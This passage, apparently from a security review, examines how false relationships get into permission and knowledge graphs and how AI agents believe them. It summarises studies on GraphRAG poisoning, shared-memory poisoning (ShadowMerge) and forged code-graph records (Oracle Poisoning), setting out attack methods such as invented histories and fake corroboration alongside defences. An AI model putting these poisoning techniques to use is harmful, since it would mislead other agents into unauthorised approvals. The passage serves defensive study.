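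That comparison mostly shows that the alternatives were poorly suited to the task. Zisad's generator labelled each record by evaluating the seven policies, so a short program containing those policies would score 100 percent. The role-based system scored zero on submitting homework because a role doesn't record who wrote the homework. It's also unclear how the model checked some conditions, because the paper's sample inputs contain only a user, an action and the name of a resource, with no author or review count.

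In a real homework system, someone could change the model's answer by falsifying the authorship or review records. Zisad did not test this, and left attacks such as prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) to future work.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, train a model to work through permissions before it answers. The system attaches labels to the user, the documents and the tools. The model must first write down which labels the request requires, then which ones the user has, and then whether they match. Access is allowed if:

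```
labels required by the request  ⊆  labels held by the user
```

Li and colleagues tested three small models on five datasets, including one in which the model calls tools on a phone. For authorised users, accuracy on the phone tasks was about 95 percent, close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, though accuracy fell by several points on some of the knowledge tests. The models refused nearly all unauthorised requests. The researchers also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions. These succeeded at most 0.27 percent of the time when the user held the wrong label, but up to 9 percent of the time on the smallest model when the user held no label.

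These are good results against persuasion, but Li and colleagues tested only correct labels. The labels sit in the system prompt, where the user can't edit them directly. If the system filled them in from a permission graph, anyone who could change the graph could also change the labels.

One of their experiments comes close. They inserted false statements into the process for users who did have permission, such as a claim that the permissions did not match, and the refusal rate rose from 0 to 100 percent. They did not report the opposite case, where an unauthorised user gets a false "match". The model seems to follow whatever its written reasoning states, so a false match might be just as effective at getting an unauthorised user approved.

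### Judging requests without a rule

Many access decisions have no agreed rule behind them. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) studied smartphone permission requests, where the right answer often depends on the owner's preferences. They collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people in the United States and Britain. The requests came from 14 well-known apps and were for access to things like the camera, contacts or location. Some included a scenario, such as pressing a button to call a driver.

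Six language models agreed with the majority of participants on 75 to 86 percent of the requests. All of them allowed the six requests that were essential to what the user was doing. The researchers judged another six requests to be unjustified. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 denied all of these, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each denied only three, and the majority of participants denied four.

Each participant also wrote a short statement of their privacy preferences. When GPT-4o received this statement, its agreement with the participant's own choices rose from 66 to 70 percent, and the share of requests it allowed against the participant's choice fell from 16 to 10 percent. The effect varied greatly between participants, partly because some made choices that contradicted their statements. But on the six unjustified requests, the statements doubled the rate at which Mistral's model allowed a request against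 the participant's choice, from 4.4 to 8.8 percent.

A model that disagrees with the user may still be right. When GPT-4o and a participant initially disagreed on whether to grant a permission, the participant sided with the model 49 percent of the time after reading its explanation. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model was right in these cases or just persuasive.

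An app's developer could falsify some of the information in this system, for example by writing in the app's description that it needs location access at all times. The researchers mention this example but exclude it, along with prompt injection, so their results apply to apps that request more access than they need but don't try to deceive the model. Some models accepted a merely plausible argument, such as that a booking app needs the user's location, which suggests that deliberate deception would do more damage.

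### Simple guards and human review

The evidence favours the simple, deterministic guard that Babeanu recommended in the Neo4j session, at least where an organisation can write down the rule. Vatsa, Klisura and Zisad all needed software to work out the correct answers for their tests. A company with such software could use it to make the decision, and a model would be no more accurate.

A correct engine denies Dana's request however often she makes it, but a language model may allow it when she rewords it. Suppose a model wrongly allows 5 percent of forbidden requests, about the best result in Klisura's tests. If attempts were independent, someone who worded a request in 20 different ways would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance may be much lower.

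A deterministic rule can still be wrong, and people are bad at noticing when it is. In a user study by Vatsa and colleagues, participants who read policy changes in their raw form got 39 percent of the answers right on the hardest task. The researchers' tool raised this to 93 percent. It computes exactly which requests a policy allows, then uses a language model to make the result readable. It also measures how well the readable version matches the exact one, and shows the exact version if the match is too poor. The language model does not decide who gets access.

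The case for letting a model decide is stronger when the facts are too varied for fixed rules. A phone owner can't list every situation in which an app might reasonably use the microphone, but a model can take the situation into account. A model can also apply policies that exist only as prose. *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged requests for company data against written policies. Correct decisions rose from 10 to 13 out of 14 when the researchers added hard rules in front of the model and made the system deny requests by default. The system also stopped approving the kinds of request that it should always deny. The improvement came from these deterministic additions, though fourteen requests are too few to estimate an error rate.

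The other attraction is that users have to answer fewer questions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts what data a user would let an agent access. The system was right 85.1 percent of the time overall, and 94.4 percent for high-confidence predictions. Without a record of the user's earlier choices, accuracy fell to 66.9 percent. A natural design is to automate the high-confidence decisions and send the rest to a person.

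Groschupp and colleagues tested this design with GPT-4o. The model could allow a request only at 100 percent confidence, but could deny one at 50 percent. It handled 64 percent of requests and never allowed one that the user had denied, but 30 percent of its decisions were denials of requests that the user had allowed.

Their other figures suggest why none of the automatic decisions wrongly allowed a request. Participants denied 56 percent of all requests. The personalised model allowed about 10 percentage points of these and denied another 19 points that participants had allowed, so it denied about 65 percent in total, almost exactly the share it handled automatically. Nearly all of its automatic decisions must therefore have been denials, and people still had to approve almost every request that was allowed. The design saves users many questions, but the results don't show that a model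 can safely grant access by itself.

For payments, a similar division of labour seems sensible. The engine sets the limits on what anyone may do, and the model can only refuse or ask for a human review. If Dana tries to approve payment 117, the engine denies it and the model can't overrule that. If Omar approves it an hour after someone changed the bank details, the engine finds a valid path, but the model can hold the payment until a colleague confirms the change. An error by the model then causes delay rather than an unauthorised payment. Human reviewers also make mistakes, though. Groschupp's participants allowed 45 percent of the requests that the researchers considered unjustified.

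## How false relationships enter the graph

An engine, a language model and a human reviewer can all reach the wrong decision from the same false edge. Who could have planted it depends on the graph's write paths, the routes by which data is added or changed. The payments company might have four. Administrators and programs with a database password can edit the graph directly. The personnel system and the staff directory send it updates. A language model may turn company documents into nodes and edges. And if the company's agents share a memory graph, anyone who chats with one of them may be adding to it.

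An attacker needs the most access to write to the graph directly and the least to influence it through conversation. The experiments below all concern documents and conversation, where it isn't obvious that an attack will work. They measured wrong answers and wrong agent outputs. None involved a forged permission, so anything they suggest about permission graphs is an inference.

### Direct writes to the database

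A person who can run write queries can add a false relationship directly, without tricking anyone. One short Cypher statement nests the support team inside treasury, and from the next check onwards 40 more people can approve 200 payments. The same access allows changes that add no edge, such as raising Omar's $10,000 limit or deleting his suspension.

Database administrators have write access to the graph because their job requires it. The applications that connect to the graph often have it too, and they are harder to keep track of. An onboarding tool, a reporting job and the payments application might all log in with one database account, because separate accounts take time to set up and maintain. The reporting job can then write to the graph even though it doesn't need to, and so can anyone who finds the account's password in a configuration file or on an old laptop.

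Agents can have write access too. If an agent's graph tool accepts any Cypher query, the agent that looks up permissions can also change them, and so can anyone who can steer the agent. Flaws in the tool add to the risk, and Neo4j has fixed one in its own MCP server.

The evidence a direct write leaves depends on what the company set up beforehand. A database can log each query with the account and the time, but if several programs share an account, the log doesn't show which one made the change. An edge has no record of its author unless an application adds a "created by" property, and someone with write access can put any name there. An investigator needs a log or an old copy of the graph to discover that someone has deleted Omar's suspension.

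A dedicated authorisation engine keeps some false relationships out of the graph. OpenFGA accepts only tuples that fit the company's model, so a program that writes through it can't make a payment a member of treasury. But anyone with the password to the database underneath OpenFGA can write to its tables and skip the engine's checks.

### Imports from other systems

Companies often create membership edges through a nightly import, which reads each employee's department from the personnel system and adds the matching edge. If someone changes Dana's department from "Support" to "Treasury", the import makes her a member of treasury that night without any component malfunctioning.

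People who can add false relationships to the graph include personnel staff, help desk workers and managers who update their team's records. They may not know that a department field controls payments. In a staff directory, the owner of a group can often add members without asking anyone in treasury. Some directories compute a group's membership from attributes such as job title. If a rule puts every "treasury analyst" in the treasury group, and employees can edit their own titles, they can give themselves access.

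The import's rules limit the damage a false personnel record can do. If the import creates only membership edges for individuals, a false record can give Dana authority over 200 payments, but it can't make the whole support team an approver on an account. An import that also copies the organisation chart is more dangerous, because a false record that moves support under treasury could create the nesting edge, with its 8,000 person-payment pairs. The change would look like an ordinary reorganisation to a busy administrator.

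Imports also have to match records to nodes. Suppose a contractor with the same name as Omar joins the company. An import that matches people by name could attach the contractor's login to Omar's node, which would give the contractor treasury's approval rights even though every record in the personnel system is correct. Someone could also deliberately add a false edge, so that a query reads different records even though every record is still true.

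The evidence of a false import is split between two systems. In the graph's log, Dana's new edge is one of perhaps hundreds of changes that the import account made at two in the morning. The personnel system, which a different part of the organisation runs, logs who changed her department. If an administrator deletes only the edge, the import may restore it the next day from the uncorrected record.

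On the other hand, imports can help expose direct writes. A full import that rebuilds all memberships removes any membership edge with no counterpart in the source. An incremental import, which processes only the records that changed, leaves such an edge in place indefinitely. A company that relies on incremental imports can regularly compare the graph with its sources and investigate every edge without a match. This comparison wouldn't catch Dana's new membership, though, because the false edge matches the false record.

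### Documents that a model turns into edges

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model. GraphRAG first builds a graph from the documents. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The system cuts the documents into chunks, and a language model extracts entities and relationships from each chunk. The system then merges these into one graph, divides it into communities of related nodes and summarises each community. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the relevant summaries and the model answers from them.

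If a memo states that treasury now approves payments on the operating account, the system would add an edge between treasury and the account. Anyone who can edit a document in the collection can therefore try to create an edge, whether the document is a wiki page, a support ticket or a public web page that the system crawls. The document's revision history may show who made the change, but tracing an edge or a summary back to the right document can be harder because the system combines statements from many chunks.

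An agent that looks up who runs a project or is responsible for an account could easily be reading a graph that a model built from documents, although it would be unwise to fill a permission graph this way.

Turning text into a graph gives some protection against crude attacks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PoisonedRAG in *KEPo*. PoisonedRAG attacks ordinary RAG by planting a passage in the document collection. The first part of the passage resembles the expected question, so the search finds it, and the second part states a false answer. Averaged over three datasets, the attack produced the false answer 79.8 percent of the time on ordinary RAG. On GraphRAG, it did so 40.1 percent of the time with local search, which ranks individual nodes and edges by their similarity to the question, and 10.7 percent of the time with global search, which ranks whole communities by their summaries.

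Chen and colleagues explain why such attacks become less effective. The part that imitates a question contains no complete relationship, so it doesn't become part of the graph. The false answer does, but often as a small cluster with few links to anything else, so it ranks low in a search. A hidden instruction such as "ignore all previous requirements" contains no meaningful entities or relationships, so it never enters the graph. Replacing words with near-synonyms also has little effect, because a large model still extracts the same meaning from the sentence.

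*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a security paradox, because the graph structure that resists simple poisoning also enables a different attack. That attack, GragPoison, exploits relationships shared by many questions. The attacker, who can only add text, writes a coherent story that introduces a false relationship and repeats it to strengthen it. In the payments company, questions about who may approve any of the 200 payments all depend on who belongs to treasury. A single false statement that support has joined treasury could make the answers to all of them wrong.

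GragPoison succeeded up to 98 percent of the time in its creators' experiments. When Chen and colleagues retested it, it averaged 53.8 percent with local search and 10.7 percent with global search. Local-search success ranged from 28.7 percent on medical questions to 80.2 percent on MuSiQue, a set of general questions that each require several facts. Researchers have little incentive to tune a competing attack, so the retest may understate what GragPoison can do. The results vary so much that a success rate means little without the dataset and the type of search.

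KEPo, the attack that Chen and colleagues designed, plants text that acknowledges the true fact, then describes a plausible series of events that ends with the false fact as the current situation. For example, a false page might say that Omar approved payments until a reorganisation in June, when the job passed to Dana. Because the text mentions Omar and treasury, the false relationship becomes well connected to the true ones. The dates then make Dana's appointment look like the up-to-date answer to the model.

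The attacker must be able to ask the system questions and publish text where the system will collect it, but needs no access to the graph. The KEPo attack made GraphRAG give the attacker's answer 72.2 percent of the time with local search and 31.7 percent with global search. These figures include some questions that GraphRAG had answered wrongly before the attack. On questions it had answered correctly, the rates were 63.1 and 27.1 percent.

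The invented history seems to matter a great deal. In a test using local search on LightRAG, a lighter variant of GraphRAG, KEPo succeeded on questions about stories 63.3 percent of the time with the invented history and 36.6 percent without it. The attack also takes few resources. Making the planted texts longer than about 120 words helped little, and with local search, texts written by the small model Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as those by GPT-4o.

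Chen and colleagues also tried three standard defences against KEPo: rewording the user's question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and scanning the text for suspicious patterns. None lowered the attack's success rate by more than 0.6 percentage points. This isn't surprising, since the planted text contains no instructions and reads like ordinary news. Such text would be a particular problem for permissions, because they do change after reorganisations, which gives an agent good reason to prefer the most recent statement.

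An attacker may only need to edit existing text, without adding a document. Wen and colleagues made small edits like those someone might make to a Wikipedia page. In their targeted attack, changing 48 of 94,496 words made the system give the answer they wanted 93.1 percent of the time. The texts were *The Little Prince* and two Wikipedia articles about financial crises, so the collections were far smaller than a company's.

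The targeted attack may also require more knowledge than Wen and colleagues suggest. They assume that the attacker can't see the graph, but their method picks the words to change by measuring which nodes and communities matter most. An attacker would probably have to build a copy of the graph from the same documents. That is feasible if the documents come from Wikipedia, or if the attacker is an employee who can read the whole company wiki, but it is much harder for someone outside the company. Chen and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison because they thought it needed full access to the database.

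In a second attack, Wen and colleagues altered pronouns and other references so that the system no longer recognised that two passages were about the same thing. This splits one node into several and spreads its relationships among them, without adding any particular false fact. Changing 60 of 134,072 words reduced the share of correct answers from 95 to 50 percent.

In a permission graph, most damage of this kind would break paths and lead to wrong denials, but damage to an exclusion, such as a suspension, could lead to a wrong approval. Suppose a memo names Omar and then states that he is suspended, and someone changes "he" to "the manager". The model might attach the suspension to a new node for an unnamed manager. A search for suspensions on Omar's node would then find nothing, and the agent would treat him as being in good standing.

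Many graph systems check new data against a schema, which specifies the permitted types of nodes and edges. In *Structure Is Not Security*, a talk at a Neo4j conference, Truta (2026) argues that such checks give false assurance when an agent's memory is built from text. At the payments company, for example, a schema might specify that only a person or a team can be a member of a team. "Support is a member of treasury" satisfies that rule because it has the right form, even though it is false.

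### Conversations in shared memory

An attacker may need only an ordinary user account to add false relationships to a shared memory graph. In *ShadowMerge*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can send messages to an agent but can't see or edit its memory. The agent stores facts from its conversations in a graph that several users share, so one user's statement can influence the answer another user gets. If each user had a separate memory, this attacker could mislead only their own agent.

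A false statement must pass through three stages before it can do harm. First, the memory system extracts it as a relationship. Second, the system merges this relationship beside the true one, attaching it to the same entity under an equivalent relationship type. Third, when another user asks the relevant question, the system retrieves the false relationship and shows it to the model.

Suppose Dana tells the agent that she now approves payments on the operating account. The memory system might fail to store this, attach it to a node for "operating costs", or record only that Dana "works with" the account. In each case, a later query for the account's approvers would probably still return Omar alone.

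ShadowMerge words the message so that it is likely to pass all three stages. Luo and colleagues tested it on Mem0, a widely used memory framework, with GPT-5.5 both running the agent and extracting the relationships. They built a medical assistant, a shopping assistant and a workplace-tools assistant, and ran 113 separate attacks. After each attack, they asked five questions related to the false fact and ten unrelated questions.

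The attack succeeded 93.8 percent of the time on average across the three assistants, from 90 percent for shopping to 97 percent for workplace tools. Simply stating the false claim worked 28.9 percent of the time on average, and only 7.6 percent with the workplace tools. A version of GragPoison adapted to conversation reached 43.5 percent. The agents still answered 97.3 percent of the unrelated questions correctly, compared with 98.4 percent before any attack, so users would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

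Much of ShadowMerge's advantage came from retrieval. Its false relationship reached the model in 94.8 percent of cases, compared with 57.9 percent for the adapted GragPoison. ShadowMerge succeeded in 93.8 percent of cases, so the model must have followed the false relationship almost every time it was retrieved.

Changing the model had little effect on the attack. In smaller follow-up tests, its success rate stayed between 86 and 97 percent when Luo and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek-V4 Pro or Gemini-3.1 Pro in either role. Rewording the attacker's message before storing it didn't change the average success rate, because the reworded message still contained the same false fact. On Graphiti, another memory system, the attack succeeded 80 percent of the time in the workplace scenarios, compared with 92 percent on Mem0.

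These memories were very small. Each began with 20 unrelated interactions, followed by one on the same subject and then the attacker's message. Doubling the unrelated interactions to 40 left the success rate at 90 percent, but a company's memory might contain thousands of conversations, including many that correctly name Omar as the approver, so a false relationship would face much more competition. The attacker also has to guess what somebody will ask, although a question like "who approves payments on this account?" is easy to predict.

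The workplace tests come closest to showing an unauthorised action. Their scenarios included finance and file sharing, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent put the attacker's chosen value into a tool call. But the tools were simulated, and the tests didn't check whether anyone was authorised to take the action.

Luo and colleagues trace the weakness to how these systems handle contradictions. The memory stores both the true and the false value, and the language model has to choose between them when it answers a question.

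A false entry is harder to detect in a relation such as "approver of", because it may not visibly contradict anything. Software can easily flag a second date of birth, since a person has only one, but an account can have several approvers. If a memory correctly lists Omar as an approver and falsely lists Dana, both entries look normal. When an agent checks whether Dana is an approver, her entry is enough for a yes, and Omar's doesn't count against it. A deterministic engine would have the same problem, since it needs only one path in the graph to return a yes.

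A company could limit each account to one approver, so that a second name always raises a conflict, but the system would still need a way to resolve it. Preferring the newest claim would favour the attacker in KEPo and ShadowMerge, where the false claim comes last. Preferring the oldest would keep Omar as approver after he had left treasury. Preferring the most frequent would help an attacker who repeats the false claim, as GragPoison does. A person could settle each conflict, which may be practical because an account's approver rarely changes.

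Deciding which statement to accept requires knowing who made each one and whether that person was entitled to make it. A basic memory graph may not contain this information. The Knowledge Graph Memory Server, for instance, stores relations with no field for the speaker. The company's chat logs might still show that the claim came from Dana's account, but that would only help an investigator after the payment. Luo and colleagues propose recording the origin of each relationship and checking the writer's authority, but they did not test either measure.

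## Whether agents believe false graph data

In the shared-memory tests, agents followed a false relationship almost every time they retrieved one. Those relationships began as chat messages, and the memory usually held the true version as well. Someone who can write directly to a graph database can make a false record look just like the records around it, with no true version to contradict it. The main study of this situation comes from software engineering. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) planted false records in a graph of program code and measured how often AI agents accepted them. The "oracle" is the graph, which the agent trusts without checking.

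### The attack and its preconditions

The production graph had about 42 million nodes and described an organisation's software, including which functions call which others and which packages each project depends on. Agents queried it in Cypher through MCP tools. A developer could ask an agent whether a piece of code was safe, and the agent would answer from the graph without reading the code.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues define the attack formally. A graph G has nodes V, edges E and properties P. The agent A queries it through a tool T and reaches a conclusion C:

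```
before the attack:   C  = A(T(G)),    G  = (V, E, P)
after the attack:    C' = A(T(G')),   G' = (V ∪ Vp, E ∪ Ep, P')

the attack succeeds if C' ≠ C and the agent's reasoning
from G' is internally consistent
```

Vp and Ep are the nodes and edges that the attacker adds, and P' includes any properties the attacker changes. This attack differs from prompt injection because it requires the agent to reason consistently, without obeying a hidden instruction or making a logical mistake. If someone falsely adds Dana to treasury, Vp is empty, Ep contains one edge, and the agent's conclusion about payment 117 changes from "deny" to "allow".

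The definition covers additions and altered properties but not deletions. The attacker in the study could also delete data, but none of the scenarios involved deletion, so there is no evidence on what happens when someone deletes Omar's suspension from the graph.

A system is potentially vulnerable if it meets five preconditions:

1. Agents query a structured data store.
2. An attacker can write to it, often because the agents' tools share one database login that doesn't limit individual users.
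3. The entries carry no provenance.
4. Agents treat query results as fact.
5. Nothing checks the entries against the authoritative source.

The code graph met all five preconditions, and any logged-in user of its MCP tools could run write queries. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also checked the public documentation of four other code-analysis products against the list. Sourcegraph, with its Cody assistant, appeared to meet every precondition, and the other three met some only partly. The researchers did not attack any of these four products.

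For the payments company, an administrator can settle four of the preconditions by inspecting the system, but precondition 4 needs experiments because it concerns how models behave.

### Six scenarios

| Scenario | False data | What the agent concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Package version | A fake "latest version" of a library and a fake successor | Developers should use the attacker's package |
| Dependency chain | A malicious library two steps below an application | The library is a legitimate dependency |
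| Input sanitiser | A safety function that doesn't exist | The code is protected against a common attack |
| Security monitoring | A fake account that receives security events | The organisation is monitoring those events |
| Code examples | Insecure code presented as an established pattern | Developers should copy the pattern |
| Altered properties | A genuine function marked as reviewed and safe | Someone has fixed the flaw |

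The first five scenarios needed 19 new nodes in total, or about one for every 2.2 million in the graph. The researchers added these nodes to the production graph, recorded the effect and deleted them. They tested the sixth scenario, which adds no nodes, separately because they altered no genuine production data.

According to the study, every false edge in the first five scenarios joined nodes that the researchers had invented. Dana and treasury are both real nodes, and only the edge between them would be false. This forgery would be smaller and probably harder to spot, but the researchers didn't test it.

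### The invented sanitiser

The sanitiser scenario concerns SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an input field and the program runs them. One protection is a sanitiser, a function that cleans the input before it reaches the database. An agent can look for a sanitiser by following the calls in the code graph from the function that receives a user's request to the function that queries the database.

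Before the attack, the agent searched for the request function, found nothing, and correctly answered that it could not confirm any protection. The researchers then created a chain of three nodes (a request function, a sanitiser and a database function). When the agent looked again, it followed the chain, found the sanitiser and concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated".

To check a permission, the agent would look for a path from Dana through treasury to a payment, just as it looks for a path from the request function through a sanitiser to the database. In both cases, it would be right to answer yes if the path were genuine.

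In a follow-up test, the agent could also see records of the developers' work, none of which mentioned the sanitiser. The agent kept its conclusion, reasoning that such records don't track every code change. It could just as easily explain away a missing transfer request for Dana.

### Nine models and a yes/no question

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving nine models a tool for querying the graph and asking whether the function was protected against SQL injection. The models had to answer yes or no with a brief justification. Whatever query a model wrote, the tool returned the same three false nodes, with labels describing the sanitiser as compliant with guidance from OWASP, a well-known web security organisation.

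The test included five models from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from Google, and each answered 30 times. The models accepted the false claim in 269 of the 270 runs, and the remaining run timed out. The results were consistent when a real Neo4j database containing the false nodes replaced the fixed response. The fake package version fooled the same nine models in all 270 runs.

These totals count six answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 as acceptance. The raters first classed them as "mixed" because they contained caveats, but the researchers counted them as acceptance because all six accepted that the sanitiser existed. If they are not counted as acceptance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim in 80 percent of its runs, and the other eight models stay at 100 percent. This stricter count is the better guide if any caveat sends the payment to a person, but the caveat makes no difference if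 the payments agent releases the money anyway.

All 269 runs also use the same question and the same set of records. They show that nine models reliably accept this particular claim, but not how often models would accept false claims in general. The package test does give a second example.

The wording of the question made a large difference. When the researchers asked three of the models to analyse the function's security, without requiring a yes or no, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false claim in 3 percent of runs, GPT-5-mini in 7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 55 percent. The models mostly hedged rather than detecting the forgery. A payments agent has less room to hedge because it must eventually release or hold the payment.

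### How good the forgery has to be

The researchers also varied the quality of the false sanitiser, using the same three models. The table shows how often the models accepted it when it came from a tool and when the researchers pasted it into the prompt as text.

| False record | From a tool | As pasted text |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: a suspicious name, such as one containing "hack" | 0% | 0% |
| Basic: a reasonable name, but a visible flaw such as the wrong file extension | 15–32% | 0% |
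| Competent: correct naming and a reference to OWASP | 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 100%, the others 0% |
| Expert: also cites a code review, a penetration test and audits | 100% | 100% |

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues label the tool results as strict counts, but the 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the competent level conflicts with the 80 percent they report elsewhere. Either way, the forger doesn't need much skill. Anyone who can query the graph can see what genuine records look like and copy their style. Forgery is even easier in a permission graph, because a membership edge may contain only a person, a team and the word "member".

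False corroboration also made false claims more convincing. When the pasted text mentioned only the sanitiser, Gemini 2.5 Pro never accepted it. It did so in 53 percent of runs when the text also cited a code review and a penetration test, and in 80 percent when the text added a security audit and an automated code scan. The same forger supplied all of this evidence. An attacker who adds Dana to treasury could likewise add a record of her manager's approval, and an agent might count it as independent support.

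Altering properties was about as effective as adding nodes. One example was a database function labelled, in its properties, as reviewed by the security team and safe in how it handled input. Three models accepted this in all 89 valid runs with pasted text, and every time in a smaller test with real tool calls. In the payments company, the equivalent would be changing the amount Omar may approve or the expiry date of his membership.

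The attack mostly failed when the content was visibly bad. In the code-example scenario, the graph recommended practices such as writing passwords directly into the program, and models followed them in only 0 to 20 percent of runs. They recognised the code as insecure whatever the graph contained. This protection comes from recognising bad content rather than forged records, so it wouldn't help against a false membership that looks ordinary.

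### Pasted text and real tool calls

GPT-5.1 accepted the competent forgery in all 30 runs when it came through a tool, but in none of the 30 runs when it was pasted as text. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues conclude that pasted-text tests can make a model look safe when it isn't, which is a good reason to test an agent with the tools it will use. They also suggest that models treat tool results as observed facts, but the evidence for this is mixed.

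The pasted-text results were very sensitive to wording. In some tests the false nodes had names beginning with "SecurityTest_V2_", which made them easy to clean up. In pasted text, GPT-5.1 accepted the claim in all 20 runs with this prefix and in none without it. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern. The researchers describe the prefix as a minor cue for scepticism, but in their results it increased acceptance or left it unchanged. The pasted and tool versions also phrased the question differently, so they differed in more than the channel.

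Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes showed the opposite effect, accepting the false claim less often from a tool than from a user. In an experiment with 16 combinations of format and instructions, it accepted the claim in every run when the data came in a user's message. Acceptance fell as low as 40 percent when a tool returned the data as plain text, but was 100 percent when the tool returned it as JSON, a structured data format.

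Two later studies found that how false data reaches the model matters in some tasks but not in others. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the same false content as a tool result and as information from the user. With false calculations, six models adopted the tool's answer 40 percent of the time and the user's only 2 percent. With false web search results, the figures were 75 and 77 percent. Checking a membership seems closer to a web search than to a calculation, because the model can redo arithmetic but cannot work out which team Dana belongs to.

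Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item and allowed it to decline to answer. The model gave a false code from a tool result in 14 of 24 conversations, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. It never gave a false code that appeared only in one of its own earlier messages. But when the prompt announced both a tool record and a text record in advance, the model adopted the false code from the tool in 57 of 60 conversations and from plain text in 60 of 60. So plain text can be just as convincing if the task presents it as a record to consult. The study tested only one model on an artificial task, and the model had no evidence that the code was wrong.

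### Asking the agent to be suspicious

Some of the defences in *Oracle Poisoning*, such as read-only database credentials and signed provenance, work outside the model. Others rely on the agent to notice that something is wrong, and most of these did badly.

The researchers used system prompts to tell models to verify every tool response independently and to treat outside data as possibly compromised, but this had no measurable effect. The models acknowledged the instructions in their reasoning and then accepted the false data. This may be because an agent whose only tool is the graph has nothing to check the data against. Yang and colleagues got slightly better results in tasks where agents could search or calculate again. An instruction to verify conflicting results reduced the adoption of false search results from 75 to 70 percent, and of false calculations from 40 to 30 percent.

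Asking models to doubt the data in general was no more useful, because they flagged genuine data about as often as false data. In tests with pasted text, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked each model, after its first answer, to review its assessment and consider whether any of the data might be unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all of the false data and all of the genuine data. GPT-5-mini flagged about 97 percent of each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 73 percent of each.

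Because each model's two rates are identical, a flagged approval is no more likely than any other to rely on false data. If one approval in 1,000 relies on a false edge, so does one flagged approval in 1,000. The payments company would delay most of Omar's legitimate payments without learning which approvals to investigate.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) proves that a system which authorises actions from text alone can tell forged records from genuine ones only to the extent that their text differs. Suppose one forged record in ten contains a giveaway, such as a misspelt team name, and the other nine read exactly like genuine ones. The share of forged records that any test of the text flags can then exceed the share of genuine records it flags by at most ten percentage points. A better model might find more of the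 giveaways, but it can't exceed that limit.

Raising a specific suspicion appeared to work much better. The researchers asked each model whether an attacker could have planted the sanitiser node and told it to reassess. With pasted text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rejected the claim every time, GPT-5-mini 43 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 27 percent. With real tool calls, all three rejected it 97 to 100 percent of the time. Part of this increase may come from the set-up, because the tool returned the same response to every query and a model told to be suspicious might have detected this.

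Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues report these rates only for false data, which is a more serious weakness. A model told that an attacker may have planted a node might well reject a genuine node too, as happened with general doubt. Someone must also know which record to suspect before asking the question. A payments agent could ask the question about every membership it relies on, but without a false-alarm rate the company can't tell whether that would catch forgers or just block the treasury team.

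### Before-and-after snapshots

If an agent can see an earlier version of the graph, a forgery might stand out as a recent change. When the forgery was a new sanitiser node that was missing from an earlier snapshot, agents identified it as a recent addition and treated it as suspicious.

Showing models an earlier snapshot of the graph did not stop them from believing altered properties. Researchers gave three models a January snapshot, which listed a database function as unsafe and unreviewed, and a March snapshot, which falsely stated that the security team had approved it. The models accepted the March version in 88 of 89 valid runs. This is understandable, because developers often fix flaws and a genuine repair would look the same.

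Changes to permissions are just as routine. If Dana was in support in January and in treasury in March, the obvious explanation is that she changed jobs. Snapshots may be more useful for an unusual change, such as the whole support team joining treasury overnight, but the study didn't test such changes.

### A second source

The most promising defence that still relied on the agent was to give it a second source to check. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues added a tool for searching the source code, which showed that the sanitiser didn't exist. With the graph alone, all three models in this test had always accepted the claim that it existed. With both tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never simply accepted the claim in ten runs each, and GPT-5-mini did so in two of eight valid runs. Most often, the models pointed out the contradiction and recommended an investigation.

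These samples are very small, so zero acceptances in ten runs is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 31 percent. Four of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were mixed, and the researchers didn't reclassify them, although they had reclassified mixed answers in the main test.

The contradiction was also unusually clear, because a function that is missing from the source code doesn't exist. A change that is missing from the work records may just be undocumented, and the agent had explained that gap away. For Dana, a personnel record that lists her in support would be a clear contradiction, but a missing transfer request would not.

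The second source also has to be independent of the graph. If Dana's false membership came from the personnel system through the nightly import, an agent that checked both the graph and that system would only become more confident in a false answer.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested what happens when the tools an agent uses to check data may be unreliable. The agents analysed small tables of business data, and software between the agent and its tools falsified some of the results, for example by attaching the highest revenue figure to the wrong shop. The underlying tables stayed correct. On 34 numerical tasks with one common agent framework, the success rate fell from 100 to 32 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and from 100 to 68 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

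When the software falsified only one result, letting the agent try again helped a great deal, because the second attempt could get correct data. When it could falsify later results too, agents often checked and still gave the wrong answer. A false edge in a permission graph is more like the second case, because it stays in the graph and every repeated query returns it, so querying again doesn't provide an independent check.

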